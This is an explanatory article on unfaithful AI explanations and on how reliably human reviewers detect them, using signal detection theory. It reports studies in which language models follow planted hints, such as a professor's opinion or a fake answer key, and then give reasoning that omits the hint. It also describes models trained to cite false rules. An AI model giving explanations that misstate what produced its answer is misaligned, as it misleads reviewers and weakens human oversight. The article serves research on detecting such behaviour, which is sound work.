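# How reliably people can detect unfaithful AI explanations

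## What makes an AI explanation unfaithful

Many AI systems give a reason along with an answer. A program that scores loan applications lists the facts that counted against the applicant, an image classifier highlights the part of an X-ray that led to its diagnosis, and a language model (a system trained to produce text, like the one inside a chatbot) writes out an argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output.

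An explanation is unfaithful when it misstates how the model reached its answer. A reviewer, who reads the output with its explanation and decides whether to accept or flag it, may then approve an answer for reasons that played no part in producing it. Much research relies on explanations being faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, and 217 of them contained methods or safety arguments that fail if the reasoning misstates the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

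### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that led to the model's answer, while a plausible one convinces its readers. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce text that resembles a good explanation, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's decision. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation of that prediction. Being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, because the judge will act on the explanation.

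An invented case shows how an explanation can have one of these two properties without the other. A hospital asks a language model to choose a single dose of a drug for a 20 kg child from four options, 200, 300, 400 and 500 mg. The drug's label, which the model isn't given, sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram, so the right answer is 300 mg. The model gives that answer when the prompt contains only the question. Then someone adds a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 400 mg, and the model switches to 400 mg. Its explanation doesn't mention the professor and instead claims that the recommended dose is 20 mg per kilogram, which for a 20 kg child gives 20 × 20 = 400 mg.

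Something very similar happens in real models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

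No explanation in words can list every computation. Barez and colleagues ask only that it identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The dose argument fails this test too. A reader who believes it will expect the model to answer 400 mg again without the professor's line, but the model goes back to 300 mg. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fall short somewhere and want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree. That makes sense for comparing explanation methods, but a reviewer who must accept or flag an explanation needs a threshold. In most experiments, the test has been whether the explanation mentions a single known cause.

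### What reviewers see

Different kinds of explanation can be unfaithful in different ways. Feature weights rank the inputs by their influence on one decision. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, compute these weights by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original on similar inputs, so the weights become less faithful as the imitation gets worse. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image or text that supposedly mattered most. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a map as a claim that researchers can test by erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the decision changes.

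Other explanations are prose that a model writes after the answer exists. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) generated some for a user study by giving a model a problem and a predicted answer, then telling it to explain in at most 250 words why that answer was correct. With this instruction, a model will argue for whichever answer it is given, 400 mg as readily as 300 mg.

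Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Because it comes first, it can shape the answer, but it may not. Reviewers often don't see this text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the current models return an empty field by default. The summary could omit a mention of the professor that appears in the raw reasoning.

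Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured a similar loss between the reasoning and the final answer text. Among 10,506 responses where a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had words related to the hint in the reasoning but none in the answer. Whether such a response counts as disclosing the hint's influence depends on whether the reviewer sees the reasoning or only the answer.

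### Three things a reviewer may be asked to detect

A reviewer who flags the dose answer could be objecting to a wrong answer, a visible flaw in the reasoning, or a mismatch between the explanation and what produced the answer. A flaw is visible if a careful reader could find it in the text alone, without looking up the label. Small changes to the example produce each fault without the other two.

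| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Wrong answer | Visible flaw | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg per kg × 20 kg = 400 mg | A false figure for the label, used just as written | Yes | No | No |
| 15 × 20 = 310, and the nearest option is 300 mg | That calculation, slip included | No | Yes | No |
| 15 mg per kg × 20 kg = 300 mg | The professor's hint, which this time favours 300 mg | No | No | Yes |

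The case with the arithmetic slip resembles behavior seen in real models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, noticed that when a model's reasoning led to a number missing from the list of options, the model often chose the closest one. If a model used bad reasoning, an accurate report of that reasoning is still faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithful from valid reasoning for the same reason. Barez and colleagues are less clear, because they list soundness among their conditions for faithfulness while granting that a model can itself reason incorrectly.

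When the professor's hint favours 300 mg, a reviewer who checks the explanation with the drug label and a calculator finds no errors. But the model's answer is right only because it followed a correct hint. If the hint were wrong, the model would give an equally tidy argument for a wrong dose, which is why faithfulness matters separately from accuracy.

Readers can sometimes detect a mismatch by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they can't, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility. This is a little too strong. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. Anyone who follows the steps can see that the answer did not come from them as written. A reviewer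 who has the prompt can also notice the professor's line and suspect that it influenced the answer, but can't be sure, because the line would be in the prompt either way.

Most user studies ask people to spot wrong answers or visible flaws, which experimenters can check against an answer key. Success at this does not show that people can detect unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These maps would help users catch more wrong answers, even though every map would be unfaithful. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) is one of the few reader studies to test whether people can identify real causes. It asked 80 people to pick out which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning a later sentence had depended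 on. Detection rates from that study and from studies of wrong answers measure different abilities, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people were asked to detect.

### How researchers establish the real cause

Nobody can directly observe what caused an AI's ordinary answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how researchers usually work around this. Without identifying the original causes, they make one change to the prompt and, if it alters the answer, check whether the explanation mentions that change.

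Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized the method in 2023. In one test, they gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the ordering in their written reasoning and justified whichever answer they had picked.

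Later studies follow a fixed procedure, described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The model answers each question once without a hint and once with it. The hint counts as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted answer. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young's hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, and a supposed earlier conversation in which the model had chosen the hinted answer.

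A changed answer is good evidence of influence but not quite proof. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the hint has no effect. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) therefore describes its cases as observed flips, not strict counterfactuals. Young set the randomness to zero. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Judging whether a response acknowledges the hint also introduces error. On the same 10,276 influenced responses, one of Young's judging methods found an acknowledgement in 69.7% and another in 82.6%.

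Researchers also disagree about what it proves when an explanation omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than false. They drew many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 tries, that chance was close to 0.9 for one small model and below 0.5 for two others. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra tries made almost no difference for these models. They also removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning a model had written when the hint was there. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence even when it didn't mention the hint.

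The objection is of little help to somebody deciding about the 400 mg dose, because the one text the reviewer reads leaves out what tipped the answer. But it does limit what "unfaithful" means in a hint study: the explanation omitted a decisive hint, though the sentences it did contain may still have influenced the answer. Mentioning the hint is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the other steps may have played no part in producing the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model could pass every behavioural test while its explanation never drew on the real cause.

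In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) asked models after each answer whether they had noticed any hints. Under ordinary instructions, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign of deliberate omission. That seems hard to defend, because the hint was still in the conversation and the model could process it again when answering the follow-up. And when Mehta told models in advance to look for hints, they reported one in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

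When these cases are used to test reviewers, it matters whether the hint points to a right or wrong answer. Mehta and *CRoS* point every hint at a wrong answer. This makes the influence easy to see, but it also makes every unfaithful item a wrong answer, so a reviewer who knew the label's dose would flag them all without considering the professor's hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* instead takes problems that the model got wrong and hints at the right answer. A test of reviewers also needs sound items. For comparison, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses cases in which the hint agrees with the answer the model gave without it.

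Researchers can also change the written reasoning, rather than the prompt, and see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots. In the dose example, if a researcher changes 20 mg per kilogram to 10 and the model still answers 400 mg, the multiplication was not producing the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

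Lanham and colleagues do not consider any one of these tests conclusive. A model can fix its answer before writing its reasoning and still give the true reason, as it would if it settled on 400 mg because of the professor and then wrote that. Barez and colleagues add that deleting a step may not change the answer because the model can reach it in another way, and that an edited text may differ so much from the model's own writing that this difference alone changes the answer. Levy and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later one, and checked whether its meaning had changed. This test shows which sentences depend on which, but not what decided the answer.

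Researchers can judge most firmly whether an explanation is faithful when they have trained the cause of the answer into the model themselves. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no by applying a hidden rule to ten named fields. Some copies also learned to state the true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule that shared no field with the true one. In their example, the model answers yes because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, but its explanation cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a related approach, training a model on randomly generated preferences without ever teaching it to explain them. Between two points in the same training run, the faithfulness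 score of the model's reports about its own preferences rose from about 0.25 to 0.83, while its decision score rose only from 0.82 to 0.92.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this control made their setup less realistic. They kept only copies that matched their rule on more than 95% of test cases, so a few answers may still have had other causes. They also produced the false explanations by training on a rule chosen to have nothing in common with the real one. The argument for 400 mg, by contrast, was a response to one question and one hint, and it fits the case closely. Reviewers who can spot the false explanations produced by training may be worse at spotting an argument like this.

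## How signal detection theory measures a reviewer

Signal detection theory measures how well a reviewer can tell unfaithful explanations from faithful ones, separately from how readily the reviewer flags explanations. This separation matters because a reviewer who can't tell them apart can still catch every unfaithful explanation by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as hearing a tone against noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes later uses in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

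### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that a reviewer called Amira reads 200 AI answers about drug doses, each with its prompt and explanation. In 100 cases, a hint in the prompt decided the answer and the explanation leaves the hint out, so the explanation is unfaithful. The other 100 explanations are faithful. Amira has to flag the unfaithful ones, and she gets these (invented) results:

| | Amira flags | Amira accepts |
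|---|---|---|
| 100 unfaithful explanations | 69 hits | 31 misses |
| 100 faithful explanations | 31 false alarms | 69 correct rejections |

Her hit rate H is the share of unfaithful explanations she flags, 0.69. Her false-alarm rate F is the share of faithful explanations she flags, 0.31. Each row adds up to 100, so these two rates determine the other two. A study that shows people only faulty items can't measure F, and its hit rate means little because someone who flags everything would score 100%.

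### Two overlapping curves

The theory treats Amira's impression of each explanation as a single quantity, here her level of suspicion. On a graph where suspicion increases from left to right, a bell-shaped curve shows how often faithful explanations arouse each level. A second curve of the same shape, for unfaithful explanations, is further to the right. The curves overlap because some faithful explanations are clumsy and look odd, while some unfaithful ones read smoothly.

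Amira chooses a threshold on the line and flags whatever falls to the right of it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the area under the unfaithful curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for the faithful curve. Moving the threshold left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers them. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that she can get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

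To turn this into numbers, put the middle of the faithful curve at 0 and use its standard deviation as the unit. The middle of the unfaithful curve is then at d′, and the threshold is at some point t. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The share of the faithful curve above t is F, which gives z(F) = −t. The unfaithful curve lies d′ further right, which gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes t and leaves the sensitivity:

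d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves, d′/2, to the threshold. Substituting for t and d′ gives:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For Amira, z(0.69) = 0.496 and z(0.31) = −0.496, so d′ = 0.99 and c = 0. She has some ability to tell unfaithful explanations from faithful ones and no bias toward or against flagging. A positive c would mean she was reluctant to flag, and a negative c would mean she flagged readily.

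Published criteria don't all use the same zero point. *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, compares two people who both have a hit rate of 0.82 but have false-alarm rates of 0.24 and 0.40. It gives their criteria as 0.71 and 0.25, measured from the middle of the noise curve (the faithful curve here). Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, c is −0.10 and −0.33, so both people lean slightly towards saying yes.

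If the curves stay fixed while the threshold moves from far right to far left, H and F both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting H against F at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When d′ = 0, H always equals F, so the ROC curve is a diagonal line. As d′ grows, it bows towards the corner where H is 1 and F is 0. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. This area ranges from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for perfect performance, and is about 0.76 for Amira.

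The formulas fail when a reviewer flags all or none of the items of one type, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers commonly use one of two corrections. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d′. The log-linear rule was usually more accurate and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. In one condition with 100 trials and a very lax criterion, it turned a true d′ of 1 into an average estimate of 0.56.

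No correction makes up for a short test. A reviewer who flags 12 of 20 faulty items and none of 20 sound ones has a d′ of 2.22 under the log-linear rule. Also flagging just one sound item would lower it to 1.71.

### Equal accuracy, different remedies

A second reviewer, Ben, reads the same 200 answers. He flags 40 of the unfaithful explanations and 2 of the faithful ones, so he makes 40 + 98 = 138 correct decisions, the same number as Amira.

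| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Hit rate H | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 1.15 |

Ben is much better at telling unfaithful explanations from faithful ones, but he rarely acts on his suspicions. If he moved his threshold to the midpoint, he would flag 82% of the unfaithful ones and 18% of the faithful ones, and his accuracy would rise to 82%. He may only need clearer instructions, or a manager who doesn't punish false alarms.

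The same advice would lower Amira's accuracy to 67%. With her criterion at −0.5, she would catch 84 unfaithful explanations but also flag 50 faithful ones. Her current criterion already gives her the highest accuracy on an even mix of faithful and unfaithful explanations, so to improve she needs training in what to look for, or better evidence.

Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of a radiological society noted that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This turned out to be partly because they had different response biases. The remedy was to examine every image with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Similarly, jury research has found that a judge's definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty from innocent defendants.

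Accuracy alone doesn't show which remedy a group of reviewers needs, because it can fall through lost sensitivity or a changed criterion. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that doctors' accuracy fell along with that of a failing AI, but the accuracy figures could not separate these causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction to language models that audit other systems' recommendations. A long record of steps could make errors harder for the auditing model to detect, which would lower d′, or make the model more likely to report an error whether or not there is one, which would lower c.

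Help from an AI can shift people's criterion without significantly changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with working without AI, receiving a recommendation with an explanation lowered the criterion by 0.34, and receiving a recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19. Tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

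A hit in this experiment was finding a theme, not catching an AI's mistake, so the lower criterion doesn't mean that people became more willing to flag the AI. Benk and Miller treat the shift as a harmful bias, which is debatable because the baseline criterion of 1.16 was very cautious and the explanations moved people closer to neutral. Whether a shift helps depends on how common the target is and how harmful each type of error is.

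### The best threshold

Every level of suspicion has a likelihood ratio: how often unfaithful explanations arouse it, divided by how often faithful ones do. The symbol β stands for this ratio at the threshold. The threshold that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is at:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

c = ln β / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm and p is the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are faulty, so (1 − p)/p is the number of sound items for each faulty one. A false alarm might take up an hour of a pharmacist's time, and a miss might let a bad dose through.

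The first formula comes from comparing the expected losses of accepting and flagging an item. The expected loss from accepting it is the probability that it is faulty times the loss from a miss. The expected loss from flagging it is the probability that it is sound times the loss from a false alarm. These are equal at the best threshold, and rearranging that equation gives β. The second formula holds because, with two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at the midpoint and rises by d′ for every standard deviation to the right, so ln β is d′ × c at a distance c from the midpoint.

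This version includes only the costs of errors. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a ratio that also includes benefits.

Suppose that half the explanations are unfaithful and a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. Then β = 1 × 1/5 = 0.2, and ln β = −1.61. The best criterion is −1.62 for Amira and −0.89 for Ben. If each false alarm costs 1 unit, the errors on the 200 answers add up as follows:

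| | Present threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 186 | 96 |
| Ben | 302 | 68 |

With these costs, two reviewers with the same accuracy do very different amounts of damage, and the one who now does more damage could do less. Amira's best result is barely better than flagging everything without reading it, which would cost 100. As a reviewer's sensitivity falls, the best threshold moves further from the midpoint, until the best policy is to flag everything or nothing. When faulty items are rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so the best threshold moves towards accepting more items.

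Some reviewers also see an automatic system's verdict on each item. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that these reviewers should use a lower threshold after an alert than when there is no alert. If an alert raised the probability of an unfaithful explanation from 0.5 to 0.8, β in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.05.

### The ceiling on sensitivity

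A reviewer can place the threshold anywhere, but the evidence limits how far apart the curves can be. In the invented hospital case, the argument for 400 mg is unfaithful if the professor's opinion decided the answer, but the same sentence would be faithful if the model had used the false figure.

If every possible text is as common among unfaithful explanations as among faithful ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every text. Reading an explanation then should not change the reviewer's estimate of how likely it is to be unfaithful. Any rule for flagging texts will flag the same share of both groups, so H equals F and d′ is zero.

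More effort doesn't help, because the reviewer would find the same words in both groups by reading more closely. Incentives don't help either. A bonus for each hit might lead the reviewer to flag 90% of the explanations instead of 30%, but that would change only the criterion, and H and F would both rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

The limit on detection is usually less absolute. Suppose that 20% of unfaithful explanations contain a visible mismatch that faithful ones never have, such as a calculation that gives one number and a next step that uses another. The other 80% read exactly like faithful explanations. A perfect reader can catch the 20% with no false alarms. To catch half of all unfaithful explanations, that reader would also have to flag 37.5% of the faithful ones.

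Reviewers can overcome this limit only with evidence from outside the text. In the hospital case, running the model again without the professor's opinion would help reviewers tell the two explanations apart, even though they read alike.

In a related argument about wrong answers, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*) reason that a perfectly rational person who already has the input and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation derived from the two, because it contains no new information. An explanation can still help real readers by giving them the result of a calculation they couldn't do themselves. Written reasoning may also contain traces of the model's process that the input and answer don't reveal. Still, the argument is a reason not to expect fluent text to add evidence.

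Reviewers with a measured d′ of zero may still be missing differences between faithful and unfaithful explanations. One way to check is to train a classifier on labelled explanations and test it on new ones. If it can separate faithful from unfaithful explanations using only the text, the text contains cues that training might help people find. If it fails, it's more likely that the text contains no such cues, though another classifier might still succeed.

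### Human oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to analyse human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for people to oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. Langer and colleagues argue that this oversight works only if those people reliably detect errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They define sensitivity as how well people detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both.

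*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into conditions for successful monitoring. Signs of a problem must be available to the people responsible, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. The ceiling on sensitivity arises because the first condition is not met. If nobody records what the model answers without the hint, a reviewer cannot see the most important sign.

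Their examples also suggest what might change each measure. A badly designed interface, too little time, or poor training can keep a person from noticing signs that are there, which would lower d′. Prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence how people interpret what they notice. A doctor who thinks the AI is almost always right, or who has to fill in a long form after each flag, will probably demand more evidence before flagging, which would raise c. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) also includes the working environment among the factors that determine whether oversight is effective.

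Many changes could affect both a reviewer's sensitivity and their response bias. A course on unfaithful explanations might teach reviewers what to look for and also convince them that such explanations are everywhere. If their hit rate then rose, they would also need to be tested on faithful explanations to show how much they had learned.

Detecting unfairness takes one more step than detecting inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues note, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Detecting unfaithfulness also requires choosing a standard. If researchers count every omitted hint as unfaithful, a reviewer who flags only false statements will be scored as missing many cases. Under a narrower standard, the same decisions would give that reviewer a higher d′.

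### Where the measures can mislead

Sensitivity and criterion are fully separate only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful, and a test with only two responses can't check it. The assumption clearly fails in the example where 20% of unfaithful explanations contain a visible mismatch. A reader who catches every visible mismatch and also flags a tenth of the other explanations at random has H = 0.28, F = 0.10 and d′ = 0.70. If this reader instead flags half of the other explanations, H = 0.60, F = 0.50 and d′ = 0.25. Measured sensitivity drops by almost two thirds, even though only the reader's readiness to flag has changed.

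Researchers can test the assumption of equal standard deviations by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion instead of choosing between flagging and accepting. A six-point scale gives five points on the ROC curve, enough to see whether its shape fits the theory. The area under the curve measures sensitivity in a way that relies less on that assumption.

Pooling people's results can be just as misleading. Suppose Ben's colleague Carla flags 98 of the 100 unfaithful explanations and 60 of the 100 faithful ones. Her d′ is 1.80, the same as Ben's, but her criterion is −1.15. Ben and Carla's average hit rate is 0.69 and their average false-alarm rate is 0.31, the same as Amira's. Reporting only these averages would make two skilled people with strong, opposite biases look like unbiased people with little skill. Calculating d′ and c for each person avoids this, but each estimate is unreliable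 if people see few items. Multilevel models estimate individual and group values together. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) is a tutorial on them.

The theory also requires each explanation to be classed as faithful or unfaithful, though faithfulness is a matter of degree. A hint might raise the chance of an answer from 45% to 55%, or from 5% to 95%. A study that counts both cases as unfaithful when the explanation leaves out the hint will probably report a lower d′ than one that includes only the second case, even if the reviewers are equally able. Some errors are also more serious than others, and Guo and colleagues criticise yes-or-no measures of reliance on AI for ignoring this, since a person loses little by following the AI when their own judgment is almost as good.

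Finally, measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing which explanations are faithful. For some risks, there may be no clear answer to check against. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Experiments with planted hints provide a firmer standard, but they still contain labelling errors because models can change their answers by chance and judges disagree about whether an explanation acknowledges the hint.

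Random labeling errors make reviewers look worse than they are. Take a reviewer who flags 84% of truly unfaithful explanations and 16% of truly faithful ones, for a d′ of about 2. If a tenth of the items under each label belong under the other, and the errors are unrelated to how suspicious the items look, the study will record rates of 77% and 23% and a d′ of about 1.5. But the judge who labels the items may fall for the same fluent explanations as the reviewers. Their shared errors will then count as correct answers, and the study will overstate how well people detect unfaithfulness.

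## Detecting faults in a language model's written reasoning

People who read a language model's written reasoning often notice contradictions but are much worse at noticing missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this difference by planting flaws in reasoning about moral scenes and asking 800 people whether the text contained an error. Other researchers have planted mistakes in short problem solutions, or asked readers which sentence had influenced a later one. Most of this work tests whether people notice flaws visible in the text, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether they can detect unfaithfulness.

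### Flaws planted in moral reasoning

The scenes came from MORALISE, a set of images with short descriptions of everyday situations and labels for whether most people find the conduct acceptable. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning about each scene, ending in a verdict. Park and colleagues checked this for gaps, contradictions and invented details, and replaced any reasoning that failed. They then altered some of the reasoning in one of three ways.

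Suppose the sound reasoning in the drug-dose case is that the child weighs 20 kg and the label sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram, so the dose is 300 mg. An omission removes a sentence that the conclusion needs, such as the one about the label, and edits the surrounding text to hide the gap. A contradiction changes a sentence so that it conflicts with the rest, perhaps by claiming that the dose doesn't depend on weight. A hallucination adds a plausible detail with no basis in the input, such as a kidney problem.

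The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read one scene with its reasoning and verdict, then answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" For both sound and unsound reasoning, half the verdicts agreed with the MORALISE label and half disagreed. The table gives the share of people who answered yes, along with d′, calculated using F from the sound reasoning in the same column.

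| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict agrees with label | Verdict disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% (d′ 0.75) | 31% (d′ 1.25) | 48% (d′ 0.56) |
| Contradiction | 69.0% (d′ 1.51) | 55% (d′ 1.88) | 82% (d′ 1.53) |
| Hallucination | 66.3% (d′ 1.44) | 51% (d′ 1.78) | 78% (d′ 1.39) |

Readers didn't know which version they had, so they couldn't require more evidence to flag an omission than to flag a contradiction. The same false-alarm rate therefore applies to all three flaws, and the gap between 0.75 and 1.51 reflects how detectable the flaws are, not response bias. If half the items were sound and half flawed, readers using the best possible threshold would judge about 65% of items correctly when the flaws were omissions and just over 77% when they were contradictions.

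These figures pool everyone's answers, because a single answer per person can't give an individual d′, so they may understate people's ability.

Readers were worse at telling omissions from sound reasoning when the verdict disagreed with the label. More of them flagged the omissions (48%, compared with 31% when the verdict agreed), but flags on sound reasoning also rose, from 4% to 27%, and d′ for omissions fell from 1.25 to 0.56. The fall is a little over twice its standard error, but its size is uncertain because each cell had only about 100 people and the 4% comes from about four flags.

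Park and colleagues suggest that some people treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. In this experiment the verdict was unrelated to the planted flaws, so doing this only made their judgments noisier. In ordinary work, bad reasoning and wrong answers often occur together, so a reader who suspects the reasoning after seeing a wrong answer will often be right. But that habit doesn't help when an unfaithful explanation supports a correct answer, as when the professor's hint happens to favour 300 mg.

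Some of the 27% may also have been partly right, because reasoning that starts from accurate observations and ends in a verdict most people reject may contain a bad inference that the checks missed.

The wording of the question may have led people to report fewer omissions. A missing premise is not obviously a "factual or logical error", so someone who noticed the gap could still answer no. Park and colleagues accept that some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. They also put the same question to an automated judge. When they added definitions of the three flaws to its instructions, its hit rate for omissions rose from 31% to 79%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. People might also find more omissions if they knew to look for them.

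None of these rates measures how well people detect unfaithful reasoning. The researchers planted the flaws by editing finished text, and nobody established what had led GPT-4 to its verdicts, so even the sound reasoning could have been unfaithful.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They used GPT-4 to add words such as "definitely" and "clear" to some texts and "might" and "perhaps" to others, without changing the content. With confident wording, flags fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict agreed with the label, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it disagreed. Hedged wording made little difference.

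The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection, citing earlier work on style and trust, including *Why Would You Suggest That?* by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024). In the researchers' own data, though, trust ratings hardly changed with confident wording. For verdicts that agreed with the label, the average rating went from 3.58 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Fewer flags could mean that people became less able to see flaws or more reluctant to report them. The published averages can't separate these explanations because they appear to include sound reasoning, although Park and colleagues describe them as averages over the three kinds of error. When the verdict agreed with the label, readers flagged the three kinds of error 46% of the time on average. Including the sound reasoning lowers this to 35%, which matches the average over the three tones. The other verdicts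 fit the same pattern, with 69% for the errors alone and 59% with sound reasoning included.

Telling a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion requires the false-alarm rate for each tone. No table gives this rate, but other results suggest that confident wording lowered it. According to the appendix, confident wording lowered detection of every kind of error, by up to 10 points. For verdicts that disagreed with the label, the average drop over all four versions was 10.3 points. If none of the three flawed versions dropped by more than 10 points, flags on the sound version must have dropped by at least 11.

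A change in criterion alone would fit these numbers well. If confident wording raised everyone's threshold for flagging a fault by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left sensitivity (d′) unchanged, flags on omissions would fall from about 43% to 33% and false alarms from about 18% to 12%, averaged over both verdicts. The overall drop would be about 9 points, as observed. Sensitivity may have fallen too, but if the tones were evenly split, only about 67 people read sound reasoning in each tone, too few to distinguish a six-point fall in false alarms from no fall.

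The safest conclusion is that people flag fewer faults when reasoning sounds certain. This matters because models often sound certain. Park and colleagues examined six models that interpret images, including GPT-4o, and found words of certainty in 23–36% of outputs and words of doubt in only 4–9%.

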